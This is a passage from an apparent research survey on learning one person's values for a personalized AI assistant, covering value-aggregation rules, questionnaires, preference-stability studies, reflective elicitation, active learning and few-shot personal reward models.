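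Researchers use weighted sums anyway, partly because they make planning much easier. Reinforcement learners rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the worth of an action into the immediate reward and the worth of what comes next. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues note in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* that a weighted sum preserves this equation. A demand such as "at least twelve visits a month" is harder to fit into the equation, because whether Ana can skip tonight depends on how many visits she has already made this month. The program would have to include that count in its description of the situation.

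Weights are also easy to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider replacing the sum with a neural network, which could represent the aunt, but they expect this to harm interpretability badly. They instead suggest letting the weights vary with context. For example, a driver might favour efficiency in general and sustainability in densely populated areas.

### Floors, strict orderings and duties

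The aunt's rule is a floor, a minimum that an option must reach on some concept before anything else counts. A strict ordering compares options on the most important concept and uses the next one only to break ties. A duty requires or forbids certain acts. These rules would give different answers for Ana's three replies.

| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ana's weights | Defer |
| Care of at least 0.8, then as much achievement as possible | Decline |
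| Care first, then achievement, then security | Decline |
| A promise not to leave before her father's operation, then Ana's weights | Defer, with accepting ruled out |

A floor represents the aunt exactly, but it needs an absolute scale. The grounding function is learned from comparisons, which determine scores only up to an added constant, so a care score of 0.8 could just as well be 5.8. The system would have to tie the floor to an example, such as "no worse for him than a call every evening and a visit every weekend", and it would need a fallback for days when no option reaches the floor. Finding a person's floors also takes effort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe an existing method that builds explicit value constraints into text generation, and note that it needs expensive interactions to learn which constraints people want and which are feasible.

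Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that for any strict ordering in a finite environment, there are positive weights that make the policies that are best by the ordering also best by the weighted sum. In one of their examples, four actions have rewards (5, 4, −1), (1, −2, 8), (4, 3, 8) and (5, 3, 2), and the third number matters most, then the first, then the second. The action with rewards (4, 3, 8) is best under this ordering. It is also best with weights of 10, 1 and 100, which give the four actions totals of −46, 808, 843 and 253.

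The proof makes the ratio of the important concept's weight to the lesser one's larger than the greatest possible gain on the lesser concept divided by the smallest possible loss on the important one. That smallest loss is a definite number in a finite environment, but Ana's life keeps producing new options. Suppose care has ten times the weight of achievement. An option with 0.05 less care and 0.8 more achievement would then win, although the ordering forbids it. The ratio must exceed 16 to prevent this, and a smaller loss of care for the same gain in achievement would require an even larger ratio.

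A strict ordering also works poorly with learned scores. A network almost never gives two replies exactly the same care score, so achievement would hardly ever affect the choice. The system would have to treat small differences as ties, and someone would have to decide what counts as small.

The method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues is also limited for modelling a single person, because it requires the agent's own goal, which they label achievement, to rank below at least one other moral value. It therefore cannot represent Ana's brother, though the rule may be sensible for a self-driving car. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of concepts. They handled seven in under five hours, but Schwartz's refined list has nineteen.

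Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, judge acts by whether morality requires, permits or forbids them and by how praiseworthy they are. Some acts are good without being required. For example, Ana may owe her father a visit after his surgery, but sitting with him every evening goes beyond what she owes him. Scoring only outcomes, such as how much care he receives, would rank the evenings above the single visit but wouldn't show where her obligation ends.

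In their test case, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit someone, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The agent receives one reward for getting to work and a separate one for acting ethically. The researchers combine the two into a single reward in which the ethical part takes priority, so their learner also maximises one number.

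In the model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, by contrast, a rule matters only because of its consequences, such as possible punishment for breaking it. They mention earlier work that uses people's preferences between actions to learn *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a weightier duty opposes them. That work assumes that everyone has the same preferences, so it would not capture a promise that only Ana has made.

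Behaviour alone would rarely show which of these rules a person follows. If Ana has never lied to an employer, she may regard lying as forbidden, give honesty a large weight, or never have had a reason to lie. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that observing people is not enough when a norm must hold without exception, such as the norm that a robot sent to buy something should never steal it. It is probably most practical to let Ana state a few duties and floors, and to use learned weights for everything else.

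### Values that serve other values

Ana wants the higher salary to pay for a nurse, and she wants the nurse because of her father. The weighted sum cannot explicitly represent wanting one thing as a means to another, because it treats each concept as a separate term. Any link between salary and care has to be implicit in the scores.

De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that such links could let a system infer some values from others. Nobody's behaviour can show how they feel about every possible outcome. Yet we can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even if we have never seen them near one, because a scorpion threatens health and safety, which most people value. A system could make the same inference if it stored both a person's values and their beliefs about what causes what.

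The proposal adds up an outcome's worth for its own sake and its effects on other things the person values:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

The intrinsic part is $r(o)$. The impact on another outcome $x$ is the expected value of how $x$ turns out if $o$ happens, minus the same quantity if $o$ doesn't happen:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x)=\big[V(x)P(x\mid o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big]-\big[V(x)P(x\mid\neg o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid\neg o)\big]$$

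Suppose Ana values good care for her father at 10 and its absence at 0. She thinks he has a 90% chance of good care with a nurse and a 50% chance without one, so the nurse is worth 9 − 5 = 4 to her. If an aunt moves in and raises the chance without a nurse to 85%, the nurse is worth only 9 − 8.5 = 0.5. Ana cares about her father as much as before, but the system now assigns less value to a salary large enough to pay for a nurse.

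An ordinary reward learner is likely to miss this. If it sees someone get vaccinated, it may conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself, when the person only wants to avoid the flu. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) makes the same criticism of common reward-learning methods, which tend to assign high reward to situations that people expect to lead to good things later. The paper constructs a simple example in which this error leads to very bad outcomes, even though the system might seem to be helping people along the path they would take anyway. In Ana's case, an assistant that treated salary as an end would keep looking for better-paid jobs abroad after the aunt had moved in.

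The argument for inferring values from their links is convincing, but the system must still learn the intrinsic values some other way. The scorpion example works because nearly everyone wants to stay healthy, so it shows that a system can predict values Ana shares with others. Predicting values peculiar to her would need separate evidence. She may also hold some values that serve no further purpose, as people seem to do when they keep condemning an act after all their reasons for condemning it have failed.

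The system must also learn Ana's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a smoker who values smoking only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. The formula correctly represents this person as valuing smoking, but it does not settle whether an assistant should help them buy cigarettes, a question de Font-Reaulx leaves open.

### Whose idea of care?

The result in Ana's table depends on a care score of 0.1 for accepting, which assumes that caring for her father means being with him. Suppose she thinks it means getting him the best nurse she can pay for. She would then give accepting, declining and deferring care scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. With the same weights, the totals are 0.77, 0.30 and 0.51, so she takes the job.

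To fit Ana's acceptance, a system with the shared scores would have to give care a weight below 0.29, if the weight on security stayed at 0.2. It would predict her reply correctly but underestimate how much she cares about her father, since she is going abroad for his sake. This could cause a wrong prediction later. For instance, if someone offered her a prestigious but badly paid post abroad, the system would predict that she would accept, even though the salary wouldn't pay for a nurse.

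Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that people can mean different things by the same value concept. For example, they write that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal share of the work. They defend a common grounding function for settings such as medicine, where people largely agree on what values like autonomy involve. They concede that this assumption fails in some societies, such as multicultural ones, but even two members of one family can disagree about what care is.

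Coherence measures how well shared scores fit a population. For each concept, it is the share of a person's comparisons that the shared scores get right, averaged over everyone. If the scores match nine people perfectly and match Ana only half the time, which is no better than chance, coherence is still 0.95, although only Ana's own figure of 0.5 matters for her assistant.

Some of the data for a personal grounding function would already exist. In the grouping method, every agent compares courses of events on each concept separately, so the answers contain each agent's own understanding, but the method then fits one set of scores to all the answers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest groundings for individual agents as a topic for future research.

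One reason given for sharing concept scores is that it keeps people's weights comparable. If Ana and her brother each had their own scores for care, her weight of 0.5 and his of 0.2 would refer to different things. This hardly matters for an assistant that serves only one person. The amount of data needed matters more, since the simulations used thousands of comparisons per concept and Ana will not answer thousands of questions about care.

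Splitting the concept would be cheaper. If everyone shares one score for being present and another for providing, Ana's view of care becomes a pair of ordinary weights, and the existing method can learn them. This works only if the designers think of the distinction in advance. (Some systems avoid the need by learning unnamed reward features from many people's choices, at the price of no longer knowing what the features mean.)

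A system could also start from the shared scores and ask Ana only about comparisons that would change its reply. For example, it could ask whether an evening visit shows her father more care than a good nurse. Her answer would reveal the difference straight away, whereas her job choices might fit the wrong explanation for years.

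## What data show what a particular person values?

Ana's assistant would need data to set her weights of 0.3 on achievement, 0.5 on care and 0.2 on security. It could give her a questionnaire, ask her to choose between options, interview her, help her reflect before she answers, or look at what she has already done and written.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it costs the person | How it can mislead |
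|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The relative importance of many value concepts | 57 short ratings | People can flatter themselves, and a rating is not a rate of exchange |
| Pairwise choices | How someone trades one consideration against another | Dozens of choices, preferably on several days | Answers to close choices vary from day to day |
| Interview | Reasons, thresholds and exceptions | Roughly 45 minutes | People may describe a rule they don't follow |
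| Guided reflection | What a concept means to this person | Roughly a quarter of an hour per concept | The questions may change the answer |
| Past behaviour and writing | Choices with real consequences | Little time, but a lot of privacy | The record covers only situations that arose |

### Scoring 57 portraits

The standard questionnaire for Schwartz's nineteen values is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("like me very much"). *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* quotes a portrait from a shorter version of the questionnaire. The portrait begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" and measures self-direction without naming it.

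To turn the ratings into a value profile, a program first averages the three ratings for each value. It then subtracts the person's own average over all 57 ratings, a step called centring:

$$u_v=\frac{x_{v1}+x_{v2}+x_{v3}}{3}-\bar{x}$$

Here $x_{v1}$, $x_{v2}$ and $x_{v3}$ are the ratings for value $v$, and $\bar{x}$ is the overall average. Suppose Ana rates every item on the questionnaire higher than her colleague does.

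| Person and value | Three ratings | Their average | Average of all 57 | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, caring | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 4.51 | +1.16 |
| Ana, achievement | 5, 5, 4 | 4.67 | 4.51 | +0.16 |
| Colleague, caring | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | 3.19 | +1.14 |
| Colleague, achievement | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 3.19 | +0.14 |

Before centring, Ana seems to value caring much more than the colleague does. Afterwards their scores are almost equal, because centring removes differences in how people use the scale and leaves the relative importance of each value. If Ana really does care more about everything, centring removes that difference too. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores. An assistant that weighs Ana's values only against each other needs the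 centred scores.

Each value is scored from only three ratings, so if Ana changes one of them by a point, that value's centred score moves by about 0.32. Wang and colleagues report that the reliability of the nineteen scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.83 in an earlier Chinese sample. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which used the Polish version, reports higher reliabilities of 0.81 to 0.90 for the four broad groups of values, whose scores each draw on many more ratings. The questionnaire can therefore show fairly well that Ana leans towards self-transcendence, but it is a weaker guide to whether she ranks caring above dependability.

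A centred profile also doesn't supply the weights that a weighted sum needs. Some of its numbers are negative, and the questionnaire doesn't measure how much achievement Ana would give up for a little more care. Adding 3 to every score would make caring count 1.3 times as much as achievement, while raising $e$ to the power of each score would make caring count 2.7 times as much. Both conversions preserve her ranking of the values, but they could lead to different replies to the company.

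### What Ana has already done and written

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* used questionnaire answers from 959 Americans. It argues that a value profile carries over to new situations, whereas other evidence, such as examples of a user's behaviour or writing style, is "fragmentary and situationally bound".

This criticism of Ana's calendar and bank statements is fair, because they cover only the situations she has faced. Her letters also depend on the reader, since she would stress ambition to an employer and family to her aunt. But she gave up time every evening to take the tram to her father, whereas she could rate caring highly without giving up anything. Using records also takes little of her time, though the assistant would have to read private messages, including some from people who never agreed to this.

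A stable profile may still produce inconsistent choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, cite earlier work arguing that people's values are generally stable but that people apply them inconsistently. To measure this inconsistency, researchers have to give the same person the same choice more than once.

### The same choice, asked again

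Kidney transplants are a convenient subject for such experiments because there are too few kidneys and people disagree about who should get one first. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In their first study, the patients differed in expected decades of life gained, number of child dependents, past drinking and past serious crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant, and obesity.

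Each session contained 60 pairs, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs. The researchers analysed the answers of everyone who gave at least 300, which was 19 of 30 participants in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

On pairs where almost everyone agreed, participants stuck with their usual choice of patient at least 99% of the time. They did so 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs in the second study. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. These percentages overstate test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked again later. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, two of their answers chosen at random will match only 76% of the time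 ($0.86^2+0.14^2$).

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one pair, for example). They were also less consistent when the two patients scored nearly equal under their own estimated weights. In a close call, either answer can fit the same values. If deferring totals 0.61 for Ana and declining totals 0.60, we should expect her to waver.

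Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often two models predicted the same choice, across every possible pair of patients. For comparison, they trained models on the answers of an artificial respondent who always applied one fixed rule. These are the results for random forests, which combine many decision trees:

| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
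|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Two sessions with the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two sessions with the fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The artificial respondent followed a fixed rule, so its 88% agreement shows how much disagreement comes from training a model on only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues take the further drop to about 80% for human respondents as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But occasional random answers would also lower agreement, and the artificial respondent never gave any.

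The table probably understates how much people agree with themselves, because each model in the first row learned from all of a person's sessions, while each model in the second learned from only one. The small gap between these rows is therefore weak evidence that people agree with their past selves only slightly more than with strangers.

A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence of change over time. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of a similar task with eight features. Participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The study classed people by how steady their answers were and how well the models of their separate sessions agreed. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for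 the 147 who were steady on both. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict a random answer.

However, random answers alone would not make a model worse over time. In the unsteady group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. This suggests some real drift within two weeks, which is different from lasting changes in a person's values.

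Other participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, in which case an assistant should give more weight to their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right and need to ask participants for their reasons.

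### One person's model against everyone's

If people are this inconsistent, a model of one person might do no better than a model of the group. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on kidney choices from 30 people in one dataset and 80 in another, apparently from the same survey that Boerstler and colleagues used. They tested three learning methods on answers left out of training.

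| Dataset and method | Individual models | Group model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, XGBoost | 91.9% | 91.5% | +0.4 |
| First, random forest | 91.5% | 90.0% | +1.5 |
| First, neural network | 91.7% | 90.1% | +1.6 |
| Second, XGBoost | 89.9% | 90.9% | −1.0 |
| Second, random forest | 89.3% | 88.9% | +0.3 |
| Second, neural network | 88.8% | 87.0% | +1.8 |

Sheraz and colleagues write that the individual models consistently did better, but these models did worse in one of the six comparisons and better in the other five by less than two points. The group model also had the advantage of learning from everyone's answers, while each individual model had only one person's. For the first dataset, the group model's inputs included response time, time zone and city, so it may have partly identified who was answering.

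In the larger kidney study, models of individuals made fewer errors than a pooled model in every group. But the individual models were small networks built for this task, and the pooled one was a fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model, so the type of model may explain the difference.

These results only weakly pass the person test. Most kidney pairs contained randomly chosen features, and many would have had an answer that most people accepted. A group model gets those pairs right without representing anyone in particular. The informative test cases for Ana's assistant are those where she would choose differently from the average person, and an overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show how well either model does on them.

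### Reasons that a weighted sum misses

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of decision. The participants first said which facts about a patient should matter. They then chose between patients in three pairs and explained each choice. Two of the pairs were controversial ones that had produced inconsistent answers before.

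Ten of the 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a plain weighted sum can't represent. Several considered only whether someone had dependents, not how many. One said that a child losing a parent was terrible enough, and that she didn't want to weigh one child against two. Suppose such a person gives 2 points for the first dependent and none for the second. A straight line fitted to those scores adds 1 point per dependent, which is too little for the first and too much for the second.

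Other participants let one feature affect how much another mattered. Two counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Some compared patients on the feature they considered most important and moved to the next only if the patients were close on the first, while others gave each patient points. When the interviewers offered five descriptions of how people decide, many participants chose the one about adding up weights, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

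The people interviewed also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some favoured patients who had waited longer because their need was more urgent, some because they had suffered longer, and some because it was their turn. A model fitted to choices might give waiting time the same weight for all three groups. If a new treatment made waiting painless, only the second group would lose its reason for favouring those patients.

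Explanations can mislead too. Participants imagined themselves on a hospital committee, and many mixed up how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. The study didn't test whether the rules they described would predict further choices. And people can produce reasons after the fact, as they did for the story about the brother and sister. (Other researchers have used long interviews to build language-model agents that try to answer as the interviewed person would.)

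Four participants changed their minds while explaining themselves. One had said that working hours shouldn't count, then found himself treating them as a sign of how well the patient would live. Six were unsure of some judgments, and several wanted more information. Keswani and colleagues suggest that such discussion may be desirable if it leads to a better account of people's final preferences.

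### Does reflection uncover values or create them?

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built this kind of discussion into a program. In their first experiment, 21 people watched a simulated farm on which four characters each owned an orchard, and judged whether one of the characters behaved respectfully. Each person first judged a few varied examples and gave reasons. The program then used GPT-3.5 to generate guesses about which features the person was using and suggest others they might consider. The person responded, could revise earlier judgments, and finally judged an example the program was uncertain about.

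The result is a "verbal reward model", a language model that reads the whole conversation and then decides whether new behaviour counts as respectful for that person. This individual reward model stores the person's values as text instead of fitted numbers. A second experiment applied the method to nine people's views on what a driverless car should do when every option harms someone.

| Method | Respect, 21 people | Driverless car, 9 people |
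|---|---|---|
| Verbal reward model with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal reward model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The first column gives balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%. The paper reports gains of 9% and 12% from reflection, meaning percentage points. Relative to the version without reflection, the gains are about 15% and 23%. The 12-point gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 points.

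The conversation did best relative to the ordinary networks where people disagreed about the concept. Participants used twelve different features to judge respect, and only two participants used the same set, so a model trained on their pooled labels did no better than guessing. In the driving experiment, people agreed more, and an ordinary network trained on 30 labels beat the conversation by 14 points.

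The conversations needed only four to six examples per person, but they took 16 minutes on average in the first experiment and 18 in the second. At the speed participants worked, 30 labels would have taken seven or eight minutes. Labeling was therefore both faster and more accurate for the driverless car. A newer language model might extract more information from the same conversation.

Another problem is that participants labelled the test examples after the conversation. Five of them said the program's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. If the program suggests that picking up rubbish is respectful and the person adopts the idea, a model given this exchange will predict the person's later labels better. The higher accuracy could therefore come partly from the program changing the person's view.

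Blair and colleagues regard reflection as a way to turn latent values into concrete preferences. On that view, Ana already had an idea of care that covered paying for a nurse, and a good question helped her notice it. But she may never have settled whether a nurse counts, and the question may have prompted her to decide. An experiment could test these explanations by assigning suggestions at random and asking people for their definitions again after a month. If reflection uncovers values, people should end up near the definition they would have reached without the suggestions, and should still hold it a month later. The final definitions should instead depend on which suggestions people received if the suggestions create the values.

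Probably both happen. Some participants kept their original definition despite the suggestions, and others broadened it when they saw examples they hadn't thought of. Ana's assistant could store her first answer, its suggestion and her revised answer, so she could later check whether she still agreed with the revision or had only gone along with it.

### Choosing the next question

Ana won't answer hundreds of questions, so her assistant should ask the ones that teach it most. Researchers call this active learning. One common method assigns a probability to each explanation of the person's choices so far and looks for a question on which the explanations disagree. The expected gain from a question is

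$$I=H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p_i)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of a particular answer under explanation $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of those chances. The function $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 when the chance is even. The second term is the average uncertainty that would remain if the assistant knew which explanation was right.

As noted earlier, Ana may prefer deferring over accepting because of the extra weeks before the job starts or because of the evenings with her father. Suppose the assistant considers both explanations equally likely.

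| Question | First option chosen if weeks matter | First option chosen if evenings matter | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer, or move now? | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Work from home from Monday, or move now? | 50% | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| Work from home from Monday, or start in eight weeks after a course abroad? | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |

The assistant should ask the last question, even though the company has made neither offer. A simpler method is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict with the current model, but this can waste Ana's time. If two drafts differ only in their font, she is equally likely to choose either one under both explanations. Her answer is then as unpredictable as possible, but the assistant learns nothing about her values from it.

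Keswani and colleagues (2024) compared both methods with randomly chosen questions, using 50 simulated respondents per setting, who each answered up to 50 comparisons. When a respondent's preferences stayed fixed, both methods learned them faster than random questioning. The method based on disagreeing explanations also performed well when respondents made errors mainly on close choices, as people seem to do.

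Active learning did worse when simulated respondents switched to entirely new weights partway through. With five features, the first method recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons. With ten, both methods did no better than random questions after the switch, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their earlier questions to refine their estimate of the old weights. The advantage over random questions also shrank or disappeared when the weights varied a lot from one question to the next, and when the respondent used if-then rules or facts that the model lacked. The interviews suggest that real people often use such rules.

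Close choices are the most informative about where a person draws the line, but people are also least consistent on them. An assistant that looks for informative questions will therefore tend to collect unreliable answers. If it assumes that Ana answers the last question in the table correctly 90% of the time, one answer raises its confidence in an explanation from 50% to 90%. If she is right only 70% of the time, its confidence should rise only to 70%.

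Asking again helps if the inconsistency is random. Suppose Ana gives the wrong answer to a close question 15% of the time. The majority of three independent answers would be wrong only 6% of the time. But if she answers one way after visiting her father and another way after a good call with the hospital, she would probably give the same answer all three times if asked in one evening. The assistant would have to ask on different days and record what had happened on each.

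## How can a system learn one person's values from little data?

Suppose Ana answers thirty well-chosen questions over two weeks. That is a lot to ask of her, but far too few answers to train a reward model from scratch. The program that scored the simulated firefighters' options needed 10,000 comparisons per concept, and UltraFeedback, a common training set for language models, contains about 61,000 comparisons.

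Thirty answers would be too few to determine Ana's values even if she never made a mistake. One widely used reward model represents each reply as 4,096 numbers, so if Ana's reward is a weighted sum of them, a program has to find 4,096 weights. Countless sets of weights would fit all thirty answers but give different predictions for her next one.

The common solution is to learn most of the model from many people and only a small part from Ana. Methods differ mainly in the form of this personal part, which can be a few dozen numbers, a small network or a page of text.

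### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give one of the simplest designs, the reward-feature model. The reward of reply $y$ in situation $x$ for person $h$ is

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_k w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a learned reward feature shared by everyone, and $w_{h,k}$ is the weight this person gives it. The formula resembles the weighted sum of value concepts, but nobody chooses or names the features, and a weight can be negative when the person dislikes a feature.

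Training uses ordinary pairwise comparisons, each with an anonymous label for the person who made the choice. A language model reads a reply and outputs, for example, 32 numbers, one per feature. Training jointly adjusts the language model and a separate list of 32 weights for each rater to make everyone's recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. When Ana and Marko pick opposite drafts, a pooled model has to compromise between them, but this system can learn a feature on which the drafts differ and give the two people opposite weights.

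After training, the program freezes the features. For a newcomer it fits only the 32 weights, which is a standard statistical problem called logistic regression. Its loss has a single valley, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor solution. Each observed choice moves the weights by

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\eta\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen reply's features minus the rejected reply's, $p$ is the probability the model had given to the choice, and $\eta$ is the step size. The weights move further when $p$ is lower.

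In an example with two features, the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 1. Ana picks a draft that scores 1 higher than the other on the first feature and 1 lower on the second, so $\Delta$ is (1, −1). The model's predicted probability of this choice was 0.50, so the weights become (0.5, −0.5). The reward difference between the drafts is now 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1, which raises the predicted probability of the same choice to 0.73.

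Ana may have wanted more of the first feature or less of the second, and the update treats these explanations equally. The model therefore still gives each option a 50% chance when a pair differs by (1, 1). If Ana picks the option with more of both features, the same rule moves her weights to (1, 0), so the first feature alone explains both of her choices. If she rejects it, the weights move to (0, −1), and the second feature alone explains both. A real program goes through all her comparisons many times, making smaller updates.

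### How many comparisons a newcomer needs

Barreto and colleagues tested the model on simulated people, whose true preferences they knew. They wrote programs to measure 13 properties of a text, such as its length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the question. They randomly assigned each simulated person a like or dislike for each property, and that person always chose the reply with the higher total score. Sixty of them labelled the UltraFeedback replies for training, and 500 others served as newcomers. The model had no access to the 13 properties and learned its own 32 features, starting from a small language model.

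| Comparisons from each newcomer | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model without personal weights predicted 62.6% correctly, so with five comparisons or fewer, a personal model was less accurate for a newcomer than the pooled one. One remedy is to start from the average person's weights and let the first few answers change them only slightly. The figure for 30 comparisons is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way.

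The most informative alternative froze the pooled model's 1,024 internal features and fitted new weights to each new person's ten comparisons. It reached only 62.9%, no better than the pooled model. Pooled training does little to preserve a feature that half the raters like and half dislike, because its effects cancel. The features need to come from training that records which rater made each choice. Two designs that added small networks did even worse, at 55% and 52% with ten comparisons, and stayed below 58% with a hundred.

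The number of raters matters more than the number of comparisons from each. If $m$ raters each make $n$ comparisons, the variance of a model's measured error around its true error is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n}+B\right)$$

where $W$ is the variation within one rater's comparisons and $B$ is the variation between raters. With 6,000 comparisons from 60 people, this is $W/6000+B/60$. If 6,000 people make one comparison each, the second term falls to $B/6000$. Asking the same 60 people more questions would never reduce it. In practice each rater has to make several comparisons, because a single one reveals very little about that rater's weights.

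These simulated people are much easier to model than Ana, because their preferences never waver and a taste for adverbs is far simpler than an idea of care. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as stand-ins for users, training on all but one and fitting the last with 50 comparisons. The personal model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But each stand-in had learned from many people's choices, so this did not test the method on individuals.

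### Other ways to store a person

| Method | What it keeps about Ana | How it obtains this |
|---|---|---|
| Reward features | A few dozen weights, positive or negative | Fits them to her comparisons |
| Low-rank reward bases | A few weights, in the original version never negative | Fits them to her comparisons |
| Variational preference learning | A latent vector | A trained network reads her comparisons |
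| Personal adapter | Thousands of numbers or more | Trains them on her data |
| Written profile or past examples | Text | A language model writes or selects it |

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses one network to turn several of a person's comparisons into a latent vector, a list of numbers without assigned meanings. A second network scores replies with that vector as an extra input. Training penalises vectors that stray from a common default, which discourages the system from memorising individual raters. The system needs no fitting for a new person, because the first network computes a vector directly from their comparisons.

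If the shared part of the model already predicts most choices, the program can avoid the penalty by giving everyone nearly the same vector, which defeats the purpose of having one for each person. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows cases of this collapse, where the vectors no longer distinguish people with different types of preference. An assistant with this fault would seem to keep a record of Ana but treat her like anyone else.

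*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the low-rank method, which represents rewards as a table with a row for every person and a column for every possible reply. The method assumes that each row is a weighted mixture of a few basic rows, so the system needs to learn only the weights for a new person. It is nearly the same as the reward-feature model, which appeared at about the same time, but LoRe requires weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

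An adapter is a small trainable addition to a large frozen network. For one 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix in a language model, the smallest adapter of the common low-rank kind has 8,192 parameters, compared with 32 weights in the reward-feature model. The adapter could therefore capture preferences that no weighting of shared features can express, but it needs more data. Barreto and colleagues expect a separate small network for each person to need even more comparisons than the small networks that did badly in their test.

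Text is the only form in the table that Ana could read. The verbal reward models of Blair and colleagues keep a whole conversation with the person, including the person's reasons. A program can also write the text from a person's past choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) has a language model predict which of two replies a user picked and explain the prediction. The program discards explanations that led to wrong predictions and keeps the set that best predicts the user's choices in comparisons it held back. The model then turns these explanations into a short profile, and the program selects the past choices that are most useful as examples alongside it.

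### Comparisons on real users

Ryan and colleagues compared several of these methods on 854 real people. Some had used Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors judge anonymous chatbots' answers, and the others had taken part in PRISM, a study that collected ratings of chatbots from people in many countries, often on contested subjects. The researchers kept only comparisons on which five language models disagreed, so that obvious answers wouldn't inflate the scores. The median user had 7 comparisons in the first group and 22 in the second. These are the results with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters:

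| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges, knowing nothing about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Language model judges, with profile and past examples | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL, which treats each user as a mixture of typical users | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Reward model fine-tuned on everyone's choices | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| The same reward model, with profile and past examples | 69.7% | 62.7% |

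The pooled reward model beat every personal method that didn't build on it. It had the advantage of learning from the full datasets, including thousands of comparisons that the filter removed for the other methods. The comparison is still fair in practice, because anyone building an assistant for Ana can also use other people's data. Adding profiles and examples to the pooled model raised the score in one group and lowered it in the other, but Ryan and colleagues report that such differences are within the margin of error.

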